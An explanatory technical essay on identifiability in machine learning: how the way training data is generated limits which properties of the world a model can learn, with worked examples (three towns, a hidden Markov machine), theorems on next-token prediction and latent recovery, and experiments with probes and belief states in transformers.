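# How the way training data was generated limits what a model can learn about the world

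## The world, the record and the model

A machine-learning model gets its information about the world only from its training data, which are records such as the sentences people write, the routes drivers choose, the temperatures thermometers log and the answers paid raters prefer. How those records were produced limits what the model can learn from them. Some facts leave a distinct trace in the data, so enough data would settle them. Others leave a trace that only narrows the possibilities. Facts that leave no trace can't be learned from any number of records of the same kind. Statisticians and econometricians have studied this limit since the mid-twentieth century under the name identifiability.

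This section distinguishes the world, the data-generating process and the model. The world consists of entities (towns, people, positions in a game), each with properties. A property is latent if it affects the data but never reaches the model directly. The data-generating process is everything that turns a state of the world into training data, including who or what observed, acted, selected and recorded. The model is the network trained on that data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes an experiment built on this separation. The world was a set of city coordinates, the process was seven geometric tasks, and the model received city identifiers and task answers but never a coordinate.

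### Three towns

Suppose a flat world has three towns, with positions given in kilometres east and north: A at (0,0), B at (3,0) and C at (0,4). A surveyor records only the distance between each pair of towns, so the record is AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5.

The recorded distances stay the same if all three towns move ten kilometres east, if the whole map turns about A, or if a mirror puts C to the south. The squared distance between towns i and j is ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖². Replacing every position x by Qx + b, where Q is a rotation or reflection and b is a shift, leaves this unchanged, because the shift cancels in the subtraction and Q does not change lengths. The distances fix everything else about the map, because any two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 match after some combination of these moves. Counting gives the same answer. Three positions take six numbers, and the record contains three. Of the missing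 three, two are for the shift and one is for the rotation. Mirroring is a further yes-or-no choice.

Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, prove the general version for any number of points and illustrate it with the Swiss railway timetable. They took the travel times between five cities (158 minutes from Geneva to Zürich, 34 from Neuchâtel to Bern) and ran a standard algorithm that turns a table of distances into a set of points. The points closely matched the real map, but only after they rotated and scaled them. They had to scale them because the timetable gives minutes rather than kilometres, so this record had also lost the size of the country.

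Suppose the surveyor also records that B is due east of A and C is due north of A. The note about B fixes the map's orientation, leaving C either four kilometres north of A or four kilometres south. The note about C rules out the mirror image. A learner could then draw a correct map, but could not tell where on the globe it belongs. If a clerk instead recorded only entries such as "A and B are in the same country", a learner could sort the towns into groups but could not draw a map, however many entries there were.

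The ambiguity of a process is the set of different worlds that would have produced the same data distribution. A property is identifiable if it has the same value in every world in that set, so that unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. The surveyor's distances identify the area of the triangle (6 square kilometres) and the right angle at A, but not the latitude of any town. Data can also narrow a property to a range without identifying it. If the surveyor had never measured BC, the other two distances would still limit its length to between 1 and 7 kilometres.

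*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states the condition formally. Write P(W) for the data distribution that a candidate world W would produce. A class of candidates is strongly identifiable if P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ = W₂. This is usually too strict, so a weaker version lets W₁ and W₂ differ, but only in ways declared harmless in advance. In the paper's example, a robot models a table with a red block and a blue block. It doesn't matter which block the model stores in which slot, as long as the rest of the model changes to match. Which differences are harmless depends on how the model is used. For example, a mirrored map can be used to compute distances but not to tell a driver which way to turn.

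The definition concerns the distribution of the data, not a particular sample, so noise and small samples are separate problems that more data can fix. It also depends on which candidates are under consideration. The argument about the three towns relied on the assumption of a flat plane, and a learner who could not assume this would face more ambiguity. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, a researcher's essay, states the general point that with no restriction on the latent properties or on how observations arise from them, infinitely many combinations of the two fit the same data.

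### What training does with the record

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model's basic training task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

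A network gets the best possible score on this task when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If two worlds produce the same data distribution, the training problem is therefore the same in both, with the same best answer and the same typical course of training. Nothing in the finished network can depend on which world was the real one. For example, a network trained on distances between towns may well learn a map, but the map's orientation will depend more on the random initial weights than on the actual compass directions.

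When the training data fits more than one possible world, a network can still favour one of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game-playing agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Going to the yellow object and going to the line earned the same reward in every training maze. When they tested the agent in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The rewards could not have taught it to prefer colour to shape. That preference came from the network and the training algorithm, and researchers call this kind of preference an inductive bias.

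*What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* relies on such a bias. Its main theorem shows that a learner recovers the latent properties, up to their order and sign, if it favours simple functions and trains on many tasks that tend towards simple functions of those properties. But the theorem assumes that the observation completely determines the latent properties. The table of distances between three towns violates that assumption, as do most records that people keep.

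### Reading a property out of a network

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model produces one such list per token at each layer. A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, gives the formula for a linear probe of a numerical property as ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and ŷ is the prediction. To test for latitude, a researcher collects the activations for several thousand towns, fits W and b on most of them using the true latitudes, and checks the predictions on the rest.

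The usual score is R², the share of a property's variance that the predictor explains on held-out items:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value and ȳ is the mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Predictions can have large errors even when R² is high. If the latitudes of the test towns have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an R² of 0.75 means a typical error of 10 degrees, or about 1,100 kilometres.

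A property is decodable if a simple probe can read it from the activations, but both success and failure can mislead. A probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with the target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, an example given by Barez and colleagues. It may also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Researchers can check for this with a control task, training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much more accurate the probe is on the real ones. A linear probe may also fail when the information is present but in a form it cannot read, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

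A probe can also score well on a quantity that is not identifiable from the training data. The researcher fits the probe's W and b using true coordinates, and this fitting can rotate, mirror, stretch and shift whatever map the activations contain. Suppose a network trained only on distances between many towns has formed an accurate map in an arbitrary orientation. A probe for latitude could then score close to 1, even though distances don't determine latitude. The orientation would have come from the researcher's labels, just as it came from the real map of Switzerland when Dokmanić and colleagues rotated their points to fit.

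### Whether the network uses it

A model may not use a property that can be decoded from it. It uses the property only if the property has a causal effect on its predictions or actions. Showing this requires intervening on the property inside the network and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested both decodability and causal effect in a twelve-layer image model that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. To test for causal effect, they copied activations from an image with two objects into the same position in the computation for an image with one, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2.

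In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations across did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches predicted the count only weakly, but copying the activations changed the answer to 2. These results show that neither test can replace the other, though one small network on an artificial task cannot show how often the tests disagree in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites similar evidence from language models, in which researchers erased the information a probe had found and saw that the probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how much the task depended on that information. If erasing information has no effect, however, that is only weak evidence that the task does not depend on it, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

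We can ask whether a property of the world is identifiable from the data, whether it is decodable from the model, and whether the model uses it. We can answer the first question before training a network, by reasoning about how the data was generated. The other two require experiments on the trained network.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, connect these questions in a single definition. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, a readout g of the activations and a description φ of the world, such that

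φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w, at least approximately. In words, reading the activations gives the same result as looking at the world and describing it in simplified terms. "Simple" has to mean something fixed beforehand, such as "linear" for the readout, because otherwise every network would qualify. The equation also builds in the limit on what a record can convey: if two states of the world produce the same input, the right-hand side is the same for both, and M cannot distinguish them.

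Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input, since otherwise the network may not have had to compute it. This condition matters for the maps that researchers have found in language models. The world model is *emergent* only if M cannot be read just as simply from the output, which would mean that the task directly required it. It is *causal* if M also predicts some aspect of the network's later output. Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative continuations when the team held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

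Some researchers judge a world model by behaviour, but Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. The essay on the "correct" definition sets a stricter standard than theirs, under which the representation must recover all the latent properties, up to a simple transformation. A network that represented only which country each town is in could pass the basic test of Li and colleagues but would fail the essay's. Li and colleagues' weaker definition is more useful for questions about lost information, because it allows a network to have a model of some properties and not others.

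### How a property gets lost

The simplest reason data can lack information about a property is that nobody observed it. The surveyor of the three towns had no altimeter, and adding more distances to a flat map will not reveal elevation. Another reason is that the property never varied. If every driving log comes from dry roads, the data contain no contrast from which to learn how rain affects braking. Someone may also have observed the property but not recorded it. If a traveller describes the ruined bridge at C but doesn't mention that the streets are quiet, the text is consistent with both quiet and noisy streets, unless the reader knows something about what travellers tend to write down.

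A model can also confuse a property with something that always accompanies it in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which stood at the right-hand end of every training level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the coin appeared elsewhere, it generally ran past it. The coin was visible throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior in every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that a little contrast may be enough. Hidden common causes can create a similar problem. Kori and Russo note that if something influences both an action and its outcome and is missing from the record, what usually follows the action can be a poor guide to what the action causes.

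Finally, predicting the training target may not require the property. For example, a network might receive a town's exact coordinates but have to output only its country. The town's position is identifiable because the data contain it in full, but training does not reward the network for carrying the position within the country through to its later layers. Some of that information may remain there from earlier processing, or the network may discard it. The network can score perfectly on the task either way, so finding out which happened requires a probe.

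## Working out which differences in the world leave a trace in the data

A researcher can test whether a property is identifiable by working out the data distributions that two candidate worlds differing in that property would produce. If the distributions match, the property is not identifiable. If they differ, the researcher can use the data to tell these two worlds apart, but another pair that differs in the property might still match. A proof that the property is identifiable therefore has to show that no such pair matches, which requires assumptions about which worlds are possible.

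A matching pair often contains two changes that cancel. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high produces the same log as an accurate thermometer in a room two degrees warmer. One can therefore look for a matching pair by changing the property of interest and then looking for another change in the data-generating process that could hide the difference.

### Histories with the same future

Suppose a machine has three hidden modes. At each step it prints a 1 or a 0 and then moves to its next mode at random.

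| Mode | Chance of printing 1 | Next mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | B with probability 0.8, C with 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | A with probability 0.8, C with 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | C with probability 0.8, A or B with 0.1 each |

The data contain only the printed symbols. This kind of system is a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states change at random and emit visible symbols.

A second machine has only two modes, C and D. Mode D prints 1 with probability 0.9, stays put with probability 0.8 and moves to C with probability 0.2. Mode C works as before, except that it moves to D with probability 0.2. This machine produces every sequence of symbols with the same probability as the first. Modes A and B print 1 equally often and lead to C equally often, so merging them into D doesn't affect the output. A third machine could keep all three modes but let A and B stay put with probability 0.8 where the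 first machine swaps them, and the probabilities would still be the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the symbols whether the machine is in A or B, whether A and B alternate, or whether they are two modes at all. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that this is the normal situation, since infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process.

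The symbols do carry information about whether the machine is in C. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between {A, B} and C, and the machine prints a 1. The probability of {A, B} becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The machine then moves, so the probability that it is now in A or B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. If the first symbol had been 0, the same steps would give 0.308. The calculation does not depend on how the 0.74 divides between A and B.

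Two histories share a *predictive state* if they imply the same distribution over possible futures. A predictor can treat such histories as one without predicting any worse. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that these states are the unique smallest set that predicts as well as possible. They call them causal states, using "cause" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another.

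*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* explains that predictive states differ from the machine's hidden states because a predictive state is a group of histories, which a hidden state generally is not. In the example, the chance that the next symbol is 1 is 0.722 after the history 1, 1 and 0.375 after 1, 0. Longer histories give further values, so a machine with three modes can require a predictor with a great many states, none of which distinguishes A from B.

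A second measurement at each step can supply the missing information. Suppose the machine also has a lamp, whose colour is recorded along with each symbol. The lamp shows red 70% of the time in A, 30% in B and 50% in C, and green otherwise. If A and B start out equally likely and the first entry is "1, red", the probabilities become 0.63 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.10 for C. The machine will probably have moved from A to B by the next step, so the chance of red falls to 0.442. After "1, green" it would be 0.558. In the machine where A and B don't alternate, the chance of red would instead be 0.558 after "1, red" and 0.442 after "1, green". The record can now be used to distinguish the alternating machine from the other two. The only remaining ambiguity is which mode is called A and which is called B, and this is harmless because the mode that shows red more often can still be identified.

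If A led to C more often than B did, later symbols would carry some trace of the difference between A and B, even without a lamp.

### Belief states inside trained networks

The observer's probabilities for the hidden states, given the history so far, form a *belief state*. For the machine without a lamp, the belief after a single 1 is 0.37 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.26 for C. The general update multiplies the old belief η, a row of probabilities, by a matrix for the observed symbol x and rescales the result to sum to 1:

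η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the system prints x and moves from state i to state j, and **1** is a column of ones.

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol come to represent these beliefs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of a three-state hidden Markov model called Mess3. The correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe on the 64 activations of the final layer recovered that fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting a flexible probe.

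Their second process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit does not help predict the second, but a network has to retain it to predict the third. In the trained transformer, distances between activations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The belief states were missing from the final layer and appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. This fits the theory, since the network needs the first bit later but does not need it to output the next symbol. Training on the next symbol thus preserves differences that matter for any later symbol. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols, and they did not test whether the networks used the belief states.

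A network can score well on a belief probe without encoding the actual hidden state. In the three-mode machine, an observer who starts with A and B equally likely will always give them equal probability. A network that stored only their combined probability would score perfectly on a probe for the full belief, but a probe for whether the machine was actually in A or B would do no better than chance.

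Several follow-up papers used more complicated processes. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 sources, without any label for the source. The probe recovered a joint belief about the source and its state with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 in an untrained network. Even random weights pass on a good deal of information about recent symbols, so a probe's score needs to be compared with this baseline. The joint belief varies in five dimensions and the next-symbol probabilities in only two, so the network again kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol.

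In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10, and the trained network used about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, networks still began by treating them as separate, which made them somewhat less accurate, and only later added dimensions. A network can therefore miss a dependence for part of its training even when the data contain evidence of it. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski (2025) traces other departures from the ideal update to attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from earlier tokens. *Beliefs in feedback*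 (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents.

In all these experiments, the researchers trained a network on the process itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. On later symbols, belief probes on the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the probes did better than the true next-symbol probabilities, or their logarithms, could explain.

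Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the stored belief with a different one, and the model's predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is evidence that the model uses the stored belief, but a belief state includes the next-symbol probabilities, and those could account for the change in output. The probe scores should also be discounted somewhat, because most families gave surprisingly high scores even on sequences with little or no memory.

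Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026) got around this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding one. A language model wrote normal-looking documents while a hidden variable with eight values nudged its word choice. The variable usually kept its value from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. A probe could read a belief about the variable from a smaller model trained on these documents, with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess was right 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew how the first model worked.

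A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any value at random still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the main model's score therefore came from recognising the style of each value, and knowledge of the ring added about 0.08. The main model did learn something about the ring, though. Its average activations for the eight values contained a circle in the correct order, and that order fitted better than any of the other 2,519.

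### Rotated worlds

Records without an order need a different analysis, because there is no future to compare. Suppose each record describes one town, and two latent properties, temperature z₁ and rainfall z₂, are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. An instrument turns them into a reading x = g(z₁, z₂). Now define two new quantities by rotating the pair through 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

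The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent and standard normal. In a second candidate world, u and v are the real properties of towns, and the instrument undoes the rotation before applying g. Both worlds produce the same readings. A network that stored "warm and wet" and "warm and dry" would fit the data as well as one that stored temperature and rainfall.

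A rotation can leave a trace when the properties are not normal. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, for example, and rotating them can turn the square onto its corner. This is why independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, can recover non-normal sources from a linear mixture. Nonlinear instruments are different, because independent sources are not identifiable from a general nonlinear mixture, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. If we stretch the latent properties until they are independent normal variables, rotate them, and then reverse the stretching, the new properties have the same distribution as the old ones and fit the data equally well. With the rotation above, a town at the 90th percentile for temperature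 and the 50th for rainfall ends up at the 82nd percentile of both new properties.

Recording another variable can make the rotation detectable. Suppose each record also includes the season. In winter both properties have variance 1, but in summer the variance of temperature rises to 4. The rotated quantities u and v are still uncorrelated in winter, but in summer their correlation is 0.6. Given that the true properties are independent within each season, a learner can rule out u and v as the true properties.

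Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem in 2020, for a model called the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. Write s for the auxiliary variable, which could be a season, a time or a domain such as the hospital that a scan came from. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The latent properties are independent of one another once s is known, and each follows a distribution from a standard family (the exponential family) with k parameters that depend on s. For a normal distribution k is 2.
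- The instrument gives different readings for different latent values, apart from added noise, and works in the same way for every value of s.
- With n latent properties, s takes at least nk + 1 values at which the parameters vary enough. If λ(s) is the list of all nk parameters, the differences λ(s₁) − λ(s₀), λ(s₂) − λ(s₀) and so on, up to the last, must be linearly independent.

If the properties are normally distributed and the instrument is smooth, the data then determine each property except for its place in the list, its scale and its origin. Recovering temperature and rainfall would require data from five seasons or places with suitably different means and variances. Two seasons are enough to rule out a 45-degree rotation, but the theorem also has to rule out every nonlinear alternative. The second assumption is easy to overlook, but if the instrument also behaves differently in summer,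 a change in the readings may come from the weather or from the instrument.

### What next-token prediction fixes

For language models, theorists usually start by comparing two models rather than two worlds. The final layer of a language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x). Each possible next token y has its own list g(y), and the model's probability for y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every g(y) by the inverse of M's transpose leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. Next-token probabilities can therefore determine the representation only up to an invertible linear transformation.

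Earlier theorems showed that two models with identical predictions can differ only by a linear transformation if their representations have the same size and satisfy a diversity condition. The condition requires the representations of texts, and the differences between token vectors, to span all the available dimensions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop both requirements. Suppose f(x), the representation of a text x, has three dimensions but the differences between token vectors lie in a plane. The part of f(x) perpendicular to the plane never affects a probability, so it could contain anything. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with identical predictions match up to a linear transformation once such parts are removed.

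They use this result to explain why language models contain so many linear patterns. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" tends to run parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds in every model with the same predictions or in none of them. It would then come from the text distribution rather than the random initial weights. But the theorem only compares models with each other, not with the world. Two perfect predictors of the three-mode machine would agree with each other, yet neither would distinguish A from B. The theorem also requires identical predictions, and separately trained models only come close to that.

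A probe could read information in a model's activations that plays no part in its predictions. For example, Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs a perfect next-token predictor whose activations include a randomly drifting quantity that the output ignores. The theorems also concern only the final representation, so they don't cover earlier layers. In the experiment with random bits, the final layer was the one that lacked the full belief.

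Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do connect the representation to the world. In their model of text, discrete concepts such as topic and sentiment generate both the context x and the next token y. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be all the possible combinations of concept values. Their theorem states that

f(x) ≈ A[log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

where A is a matrix and b a constant. In words, the representation is roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would give each combination after reading the context.

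The theorem needs the diversity condition and three more assumptions. First, the context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, so that ε, the total probability of every combination of concepts except the most likely one, is close to 0. Second, different next tokens on their own must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. Third, once the context is known, changing the next token must barely change the concepts' log-probabilities. Together, these assumptions mean that almost all the evidence about the concepts must come from the context.

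Even then, a probe may not be able to recover every concept. The matrix A has one column for each combination, and twenty yes-or-no concepts make over a million combinations. One of the models that Balcells and colleagues studied has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and a matrix that maps a million numbers to a few thousand has no inverse. The ideal reader also knows only what the text reveals. For the three-mode machine, a reader who starts out considering modes A and B equally likely would never give either more than half the probability, so ε would be at least 0.5 whenever A or B was the most likely mode.

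### A preference for simple functions

When several worlds fit the data, a network's preference for simple functions can determine which one it learns. To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues write every variable as +1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in its longest product. For a network that works in stages, they add up the degrees of the stages, and a lower total means a simpler network.

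A small example shows how this can favour the true latent properties. Let these be z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 or −1, and let the record contain x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁z₂. Computing z₂ directly from the record takes the product x₁x₂, which has degree 2. Recovering both latent properties first takes a total degree of 1 + 2 = 3, and reading off z₂ adds 1, so the direct route has the lower total for this one task. With three more tasks, z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, solving all four directly takes a total degree of 8, while recovering z₁ and z₂ once and using them four times takes 3 + 4 = 7.

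Zhang and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. On a single task, a separate representation never lowers the total cost. Across many tasks, it does once the savings total more than d², where d is the number of latent properties. They use this to derive a recovery theorem like the one in the essay on the "correct" definition of world modeling. Both theorems require the record to determine the latent properties completely, so the new one doesn't help with modes A and B. It also depends on the network's architecture.

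This result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If all four tasks had been simple functions of x₁ and x₂, the same preference would have led the network to represent x₁ and x₂. Experiments with varied tasks can test this directly.

### Adding time and actions

The many pairs of neighbouring moments in video narrow the ambiguity considerably. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that predicts its own representation of the next observation, without reconstructing the image. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about such networks by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero. In the theorem, the latent state z is standard normal and changes according to z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how long the state persists. If the network's representations are also standard normal and change as little as possible from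 one moment to the next, they equal the true state up to a rotation or reflection.

The rotation remains because rotated latents obey the same equation with the same ρ. Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot that has to move a cup without touching a nearby knife. If one number in the robot's representation mixes both positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife.

They remove the rotation by looking at which parts of the observation each latent property affects. In a video, the cup's position affects some pixels and the knife's position affects others, while a mixture of the two affects both sets. The true properties therefore have the sparsest pattern of effects. If no two properties affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and effects do not cancel by coincidence, choosing the sparsest rotation recovers each property up to order and sign. The colour and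 brightness of a single lamp might fail the first condition, because both could change exactly the same pixels.

A model that an agent uses for planning also has to learn what actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a state that changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + ξₜ

where a is the action, ξ is normal noise, and A and B are fixed matrices. The latent state is standard normal and keeps the same distribution over time. The observation determines it completely, and a network tries to predict its own next representation from the current one and the action. They prove that the best such network recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to one common rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold.

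The theorem's first condition limits how much the latent properties can differ in predictability. It requires λ_min > λ_max², where λ_min and λ_max are the shares of variance that the current state and action can predict in the least and most predictable directions of the state. If position is 90% predictable and a second property is 50% predictable, the condition fails because 0.5 is less than 0.81. Nonlinear functions of position could be up to 81% predictable, so the proof no longer rules out a network that stores one of them in place of the second property. A world with both slow and fast processes can easily fail this condition.

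The second condition is that actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. Suppose a driver always brakes in proportion to speed. Strong brakes on a smooth road then produce the same log as weak brakes on a rough road that slows the car by itself. If the driver varies the braking only slightly, the condition technically holds, but a model can fit the log well and still make large errors in predicting the effect of harder braking.

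### Where text and video break the assumptions

All these theorems give sufficient conditions for identifying a property. When real data violate one of those conditions, the theorem no longer applies, but the property may still be identifiable. Proving that it isn't requires finding two worlds that differ in that property but would generate the same distribution of data.

The assumption that fails most often is that observations determine the latent state. If a box hides a cup, moving the cup around behind it doesn't change the image. A still image of a pendulum is the same whether it is swinging left or right. Text leaves out far more, including much of what a speaker intends, an example Liu and colleagues give. Their theorem tolerates small omissions, but ε can still be large if a writer never mentions a concept.

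Ordinary data is also far from meeting the assumptions about distributions and change. Objects collide, lights switch on and off, and films cut between scenes, so the state is not normally distributed and does not change linearly. Text often comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a date or the name of a website. But websites differ in style as well as subject, which breaks the iVAE requirement that the instrument stay the same. Properties also remain correlated within any one source. The diversity condition is the easiest to accept, because a language model has many more tokens than dimensions, but on its own it yields only the agreement between models.

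In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how well current methods do in worlds much simpler than real video. They trained three kinds of world model (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, giving some models images and others the exact physical state. They then had each model predict its own internal state many steps ahead and compared the prediction with the state the model inferred from what actually happened.

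None of the models solved its task by following the dynamics accurately. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions went wrong after a few steps. On the cart task, predictions from images drifted from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes recovered positions well, with errors mostly 0 to 7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For velocities, the errors were 3 to 22% as large, and models trained on images did much worse than models trained on the exact state.

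A single image does not show velocity, but several consecutive images do, and the image-based versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM received three frames at a time. Their trouble with velocity is therefore more likely because they failed to learn it than because the data lacked it. Models that received the exact state, including velocities, also became less accurate as they predicted further ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these systems may not meet the theorems' assumptions, or that engineers may implement the training in ways that depart from the theory. Their experiments do not include text or natural video, where missing information would add to these failures.

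## The same world under different tasks and prediction targets

Researchers can test how much the choice of task matters by keeping the world fixed and changing only what a network must predict about it. Park's experiment did this with seven geometric tasks on 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants, laid out on a flat plane. Each city had a random number for a name, which gave no hint of its location. The experiment trained small six-layer transformers only on lines such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769.

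In the table of tasks below, the third column follows from plane geometry, and the last column gives the shape Park saw when plotting the cities' activations.

| Task | Answer | Changes to the map that alter no answer | Shape of the activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Shifting, turning, mirroring | Threads |
| Perimeter | Perimeter of a polygon of cities | Shifting, turning, mirroring | A sheet |
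| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | The same, plus enlarging | A sheet |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | The same as for distance, plus stretching one way and squeezing the other by the same factor | Arcs |
| Compass | One of eight directions | Shifting, enlarging | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of others | Shifting, turning, mirroring, any even stretching | A diffuse cloud |
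| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | The same as for inside | None, because training failed |

Distance and perimeter leave the same ambiguity, since enough perimeters determine every distance. Yet the networks' representations formed threads under one task and a sheet under the other. Two records can therefore contain the same information about the world and still lead networks to arrange it differently.

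A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² close to 1 for every task except crossing. Fitting the probe undoes most of the differences in the third column, so it could not show them. The R² was high even for the inside task, whose answers are only true or false, because the outlines overlap in so many ways that the answers together confine each city to a small region.

### Measuring how similar two networks are

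To compare networks, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each city and each column shifted to have mean zero. The product K = XXᵀ then holds a number for every pair of cities, which is large when the network represents the two cities in similar ways. L is the same table for the second network. The score is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

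where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that the two networks arrange the cities identically, apart from rotation, reflection and overall size.

Suppose one network stores four towns as the corners of a square. A second network that stores a larger, rotated square has a CKA score of 1 with the first. If the second network stretches the square to three times its width, the score falls to 0.78, even though a linear probe could read both coordinates perfectly. If it stores only the east–west coordinate, the score is 0.71. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most, and a high score doesn't guarantee that two networks store the same information.

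Networks trained on different single tasks had similarity scores as low as 0.48, and the network trained on the distance task differed most from the others. Training on two tasks made the networks much more alike, with an average score of about 0.85 in the later layers between networks that had no task in common. Adding a third task raised that score little. No network learned the crossing task alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the internal representations along their directions of greatest variation was enough to show a recognisable map of the world.

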